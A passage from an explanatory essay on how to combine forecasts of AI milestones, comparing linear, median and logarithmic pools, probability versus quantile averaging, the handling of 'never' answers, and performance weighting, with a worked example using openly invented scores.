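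A weakness of giving each group equal weight is that the result depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting economists into two groups, for example, would double their weight relative to each other group. This matters little on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, where the four types of expert give similar forecasts, but it could matter a lot where groups disagree.

### The pool can matter as much as the weights

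As in the earlier Millennium Prize example, the pooling method can change a combined forecast as much as the weights can, especially when one forecaster is close to 0%. Forecasts of 50%, 20% and 2% have an average of 24%, a median of 20% and an equal-weight logarithmic pool of 15%. Doubling the first forecaster's weight raises the average by 6.5 percentage points to 30.5%, while switching from the equal-weight average to the logarithmic pool lowers the combined forecast by about 9 points.

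The gap between the average and the median is larger in real surveys. Adamczewski lists the raw answers of researchers who gave the probability that machines could do every occupation within 20 or 50 years. With all answers weighted equally, the average was 12.3% and the median 2% for 20 years, and the average was 24.7% and the median 10% for 50 years.

The logarithmic pool can't be calculated from these answers, because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a pool that contains both is undefined. When Adamczewski raised every answer below 10% to 10% and lowered every answer above 90% to 90%, the logarithmic pool roughly matched the plain average. Other limits gave very different results, so he decided against using the method for a headline figure. An organiser who wants a logarithmic pool should choose the limits before seeing the forecasts.

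### Pooling whole date distributions

When people forecast the date of a milestone, an organiser can average their forecasts in two ways. One is to average, for each year, the probabilities people give that the milestone will have arrived by then. The other, called averaging quantiles, is to average, for each probability level such as 50%, the dates at which people's cumulative probabilities reach it.

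Suppose one forecaster is sure a milestone will arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2037, with every year equally likely, and another is sure it will arrive between the start of 2037 and the start of 2077.

| Forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | mid-2029 | start of 2032 | mid-2034 | 30% |
| Second forecaster | start of 2047 | start of 2057 | start of 2067 | 0% |
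| Averaged probabilities | start of 2032 | start of 2037 | start of 2057 | 15% |
| Averaged quantiles | early 2038 | mid-2044 | late 2050 | 0% |

Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same average date, mid-2044, but the standard deviation is about twice as large with averaged probabilities because they keep the disagreement between forecasters as part of the uncertainty. Averaging quantiles removes that disagreement. Someone preparing for an early arrival would see a 15% chance before 2030 with averaged probabilities and no chance with averaged quantiles.

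Averaging experts' quantiles instead of their probabilities can make the pooled distribution much narrower. Murphy and colleagues average probabilities to build pooled distributions for their panel, and find that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variance. Averaging the same experts' quantiles would leave at most √0.49, or 70%, of the standard deviation.

Averaging quantiles is reasonable if forecasters share a view and differ only through noise. Averaging probabilities is better if they disagree about how AI will develop and one of them may be right. The researcher surveys look more like the second case. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of researchers gave a probability near 0% that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, while another gave a probability near 100%.

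The median gives the same curve in both directions, which is why Adamczewski chose it, although he has little confidence that it is more accurate. The median behaves oddly when opinion is split. If 60% of a panel says 0% and 40% says 100%, the median is 0% and the average is 40%. If a few people change sides, the median can jump to 100%.

### How to treat "never"

Some forecasters think a milestone may never arrive. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100,000,000 years. In their method, a date that far away adds 0% to the probability for every year of interest, and they confirmed that the exact number made no difference.

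An answer of "never" would make an average of dates useless. Among researchers who estimated the number of years until a 10% chance of full automation of labour, the median answer was 40 years and the mean was about 508,000. A single "never" in 200 answers is enough to add 500,000 years to the mean.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute split its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two. It first asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then when this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

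These dates assume that the event happens. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the conditional median of 2050, which is the date most likely to be reported. These figures are approximate because the expert who gives the median chance that the event happens may not be the one who gives the median date.

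When forecasters give both the probability that an event will happen and a distribution of dates for it if it does, the pooled dates have to be weighted by those probabilities. If one forecaster gives a 90% chance that the event happens this century and another gives 30%, the first should get 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of the weight in the distribution of dates, even if the two forecasters count equally overall. Equal weights would give too much influence to the dates of the forecaster who doubts the event will happen.

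Metaculus often sets an open upper limit on date questions, so forecasters can put probability after the last date shown. This keeps the forecast valid, but that probability covers both "later" and "never".

### Whose forecasts should count for more?

Equal weights are a reasonable choice mainly because so little evidence supports the alternatives. In the earlier example of two forecasters, keeping equal weights after ten independent questions lost only about 0.0005 points per question. The experience of Metaculus, which has scored far more questions than any AI panel, also suggests that the loss is small. But equal weights are easiest to defend after the organiser has merged near-copies of the same AI system and removed clearly weak forecasters.

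Some people would give domain experts more weight on AI questions because researchers know the technology and experts were closer than superforecasters on the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament. Grace and colleagues agree that researchers know the technology, but add that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general. The gap between 17 and 34 years for the same milestone also suggests that many researchers don't hold a firm view.

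Experts may also no longer be the group that expects faster progress. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The superforecasters' date for artificial general intelligence was also earlier, at 2047. An organiser who gave experts more weight because they had expected faster progress in 2022 would now be moving the combined forecast towards slower progress. That would be right if the experts had been more accurate because of better judgement, but four related outcomes can't show that.

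Weighting experts by their recent records on AI questions avoids treating them all alike. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the views of people whose short-run forecasts were accurate are one possible guide to the long run. For the scores to be fair, they have to include questions where the event didn't happen by the deadline. Even then, a good record from one period of rapid progress may only reflect optimism. In the comparison of Metaculus users described earlier, *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, small groups with the best records generally did no better than the whole crowd.

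Weighting by general forecasting records could push an AI forecast the wrong way. Among the public members of Murphy and colleagues' panel, people with worse records elsewhere tended to expect faster progress on several questions, including the Millennium Prize one. Weighting by those records would have lowered the public's forecast of a solution, which AI later produced. The correlations were weak, at most 0.27 in size. Under the earlier formula and assumptions, a correlation that large would move a linear pool by about 5 points.

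AI forecasters can solve the problem of short records by answering 1,000 questions that resolve within weeks. With the per-question luck assumed earlier, the measured gap between two systems' scores would have a standard error of about 0.005, so a true gap of 0.02 would be obvious. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

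Forecasting results on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that most questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, were short-range and rich in data. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, wrote this while superforecasters still led the ranking. AI systems have since caught up, but that doesn't answer the objection about which questions have resolved.

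Neither AI systems nor humans have much of a record on long-range AI questions, so both call for caution. AI systems may be easier to test, however. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and have it forecast them, which nobody could do with a person. For now, a good short-range record seems enough to include AI forecasters in the pool, but not to give them most of the weight on a milestone ten years away.

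### Errors that everyone shares

No set of weights can correct an error that every forecaster shares, because a weighted average stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. The same is true of the median and the logarithmic pool.

In the spring 2026 survey, for example, respondents forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. AI had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. If that figure doubles to 6.2 hours by the end of the year, any weighted average of the three medians will be at least 2.7 hours too low.

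A panel's median forecast can be wrong even when some of its members are not. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Some panellists had forecast much higher scores than the median, so better weights could have helped in principle, if anyone had known beforehand whom to favour.

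Adding AI forecasters may not widen the range of forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much either. According to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecaster then raises all its AI forecasts without working out what fast progress would imply for each question.

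Extremizing can move a forecast outside the panel's range, possibly in the wrong direction. The logarithmic pool of the experts' and superforecasters' 2022 forecasts that AI would win Olympiad gold is 4.5%. Extremizing it by multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 lowers it to 1.0%, below both groups' forecasts, but AI did win gold.

An organiser could instead raise every AI forecast to allow for past underestimates. Whether she should depends on why forecasters were wrong, and Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations. The first is that AI capabilities rise together, so the misses between 2022 and 2026 may amount to one surprise, which can happen even to good forecasters. The second is that forecasters may rely too much on historical base rates in a field where these work badly, in which case they will probably keep underestimating progress.

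Suppose the organiser thinks that the two explanations are equally likely and that, if the second is correct, every forecast's odds should be multiplied by 2.7 (an increase of 1 in log-odds). A pooled forecast of 20% would stay at 20% under the first explanation and rise to 40% under the second, so she would publish the average, 30%. Both the equal probabilities and the factor of 2.7 are her judgements.

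The evidence is mixed, since the median benchmark forecasts in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed were mostly accurate. Those forecasters were more optimistic than most panels, and a correction estimated from another group could have made their forecasts too high. Recruiting people with different views may therefore be safer than correcting a uniform panel afterwards, because it widens the range of forecasts without assuming the direction of the error.

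### A trend as another forecaster

A simple extrapolation can also fall outside the range of human forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median was no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, which justifies including such a rule in the pool.

The result depends on which trend the organiser extends. When the spring 2026 survey opened in April, the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, the same as the median expert's forecast, while doubling every four months would bring it to 6.4 hours. An organiser who chooses which period to fit the trend to after seeing the latest results can get almost any answer, so she needs a fixed rule, such as always using the previous two years.

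Forecasting a probability from a trend also requires a margin of error. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 60% and has been rising by 2 points a month. At that rate, it would reach 76% in eight months. If the errors of similar extrapolations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance of reaching 80% by then is 31%.

As one more member of a panel of 339 experts, the extrapolation rule would get 0.3% of the weight and barely change the combined forecast, so it has to count as a separate group to have much effect. The rule is of little use for one-off events, such as the solution of a famous problem, because there is no series of scores to extend. It will also overshoot as scores on a benchmark approach 100%.

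### A procedure for five forecasters and eight questions

Suppose an organiser has five forecasters: two domain experts, a superforecaster, an AI system and a trend rule. Eight AI questions have resolved. Four were about benchmark scores, two about AI companies' revenue and two about the use of AI at work. Every question had a fixed date, so the organiser has scored the noes as well as the yeses. The table shows invented average Brier scores.

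| Forecaster | Benchmarks (4) | Revenue (2) | Use at work (2) | Average of 8 questions | Average of 3 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert A | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Domain expert B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.190 | 0.20 |
| Superforecaster | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.218 | 0.19 |
| AI system | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.18 |
| Trend rule | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.223 | 0.23 |

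The five forecasters start with equal weights of 20%. If the two domain experts nearly always agreed, the organiser could have them share one forecaster's weight. She could also start with unequal weights if she had results from a good test of forecasting ability.

The organiser averages the scores within each cluster and then averages the three cluster scores. Expert A has the best average over the eight questions because half of them were about benchmarks, but the AI system has the best average over the three clusters. The group's average is 0.20. The AI system's score is better than that by 0.02 and the superforecaster's by 0.01, while the trend rule's is worse by 0.03.

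If each cluster counts as one question, the effective number of questions is three. Under the earlier assumptions about skill and luck, each lead then shrinks to 3/(3 + 25), or 11%, of its observed size. This reduces the AI system's lead to 0.002.

The earlier formula for two forecasters extends to N forecasters if every pair differs by about the same amount. Each weight is then

1/N + (shrunken lead)/D,

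where D is the mean squared difference between two forecasters' probabilities. If they typically differed by 20 points on the eight questions, D is 0.04. The weights come to 20% for each domain expert, 23% for the superforecaster, 25% for the AI system and 12% for the trend rule. Without shrinkage, the formula would give the AI system 70% and the trend rule −55%.

The organiser keeps every weight between 10% and 30%. The weights here already fall within that range, but the limits protect her if she has overestimated how much forecasters differ in skill.

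The forecasts for a new milestone are 45% and 40% from the two domain experts, 20% from the superforecaster, 25% from the AI system and 55% from the trend rule. The organiser publishes both the equal-weight average, 37.0%, and the weighted average, 34.5%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The weights stay between 10% and 30% unless the row says otherwise.

| Assumption | Combined forecast |
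|---|---|
| Equal weights, linear pool | 37.0% |
| Equal weights, median | 40.0% |
| Equal weights, logarithmic pool | 35.9% |
| Equal weights, one vote shared by the two domain experts | 35.6% |
| Equal weights, no trend rule | 32.5% |
| Performance weights as above | 34.5% |
| Skill varies less (standard deviation 0.01 instead of 0.03) | 36.7% |
| Skill varies more (0.05) | 33.1% |
| Eight independent questions instead of three clusters | 37.5% |
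| Benchmark questions only, counted as one | 40.0% |
| Benchmark questions left out | 31.9% |
| No shrinkage | 31.8% |
| No shrinkage and no limits, except that no weight is negative | 25.6% |

Leaving out the trend rule changes the forecast by 4.5 points, more than the 2.5 points that performance weights add or subtract. The choice of relevant questions matters even more. If the new milestone is a benchmark score, the organiser could argue for using only the benchmark cluster, which gives a forecast of 40%. But the weights would then be based on what may be a single piece of luck. The pools are closer together than in the example with forecasts of 50%, 20% and 2%, because no forecast here is close to 0%.

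Some of these steps have better support than others.

| Step | What evidence supports | What the organiser has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start equal | Equal weights are hard to beat with a short record | Who counts as a separate forecaster |
| Score by cluster | Related questions carry less information than independent ones | Which questions are related, and how closely |
| Shrink | Large early leads are mostly luck | How much skill varies, and whether it carries over to the new question |
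| Cap | Limits improved COVID-19 case forecasts in a test on past data | The limits of 10% and 30% |
| Publish both | Rules that worked in one period have often failed in the next | Which figure to use in a decision |

After more clusters have resolved, the organiser could update the weights after each result. The averaged forecast would count as an extra forecaster and start with most of the weight.

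Publishing the equal-weight figure takes no extra work and lets anyone check the weights later. That comparison would reveal serious harm much sooner than it would confirm a benefit. If the assumptions are right, the performance weights improve the expected Brier score by only about 0.0002 per question. When the two figures typically differ by 2.5 percentage points, a gain that small would take about 60,000 independent questions to reach two standard errors. If both figures were about 20 points off and the weights kept moving the forecast further from the truth, they would worsen the score by about 0.01 per question, a loss that would reach two standard errors after about 25 independent questions.
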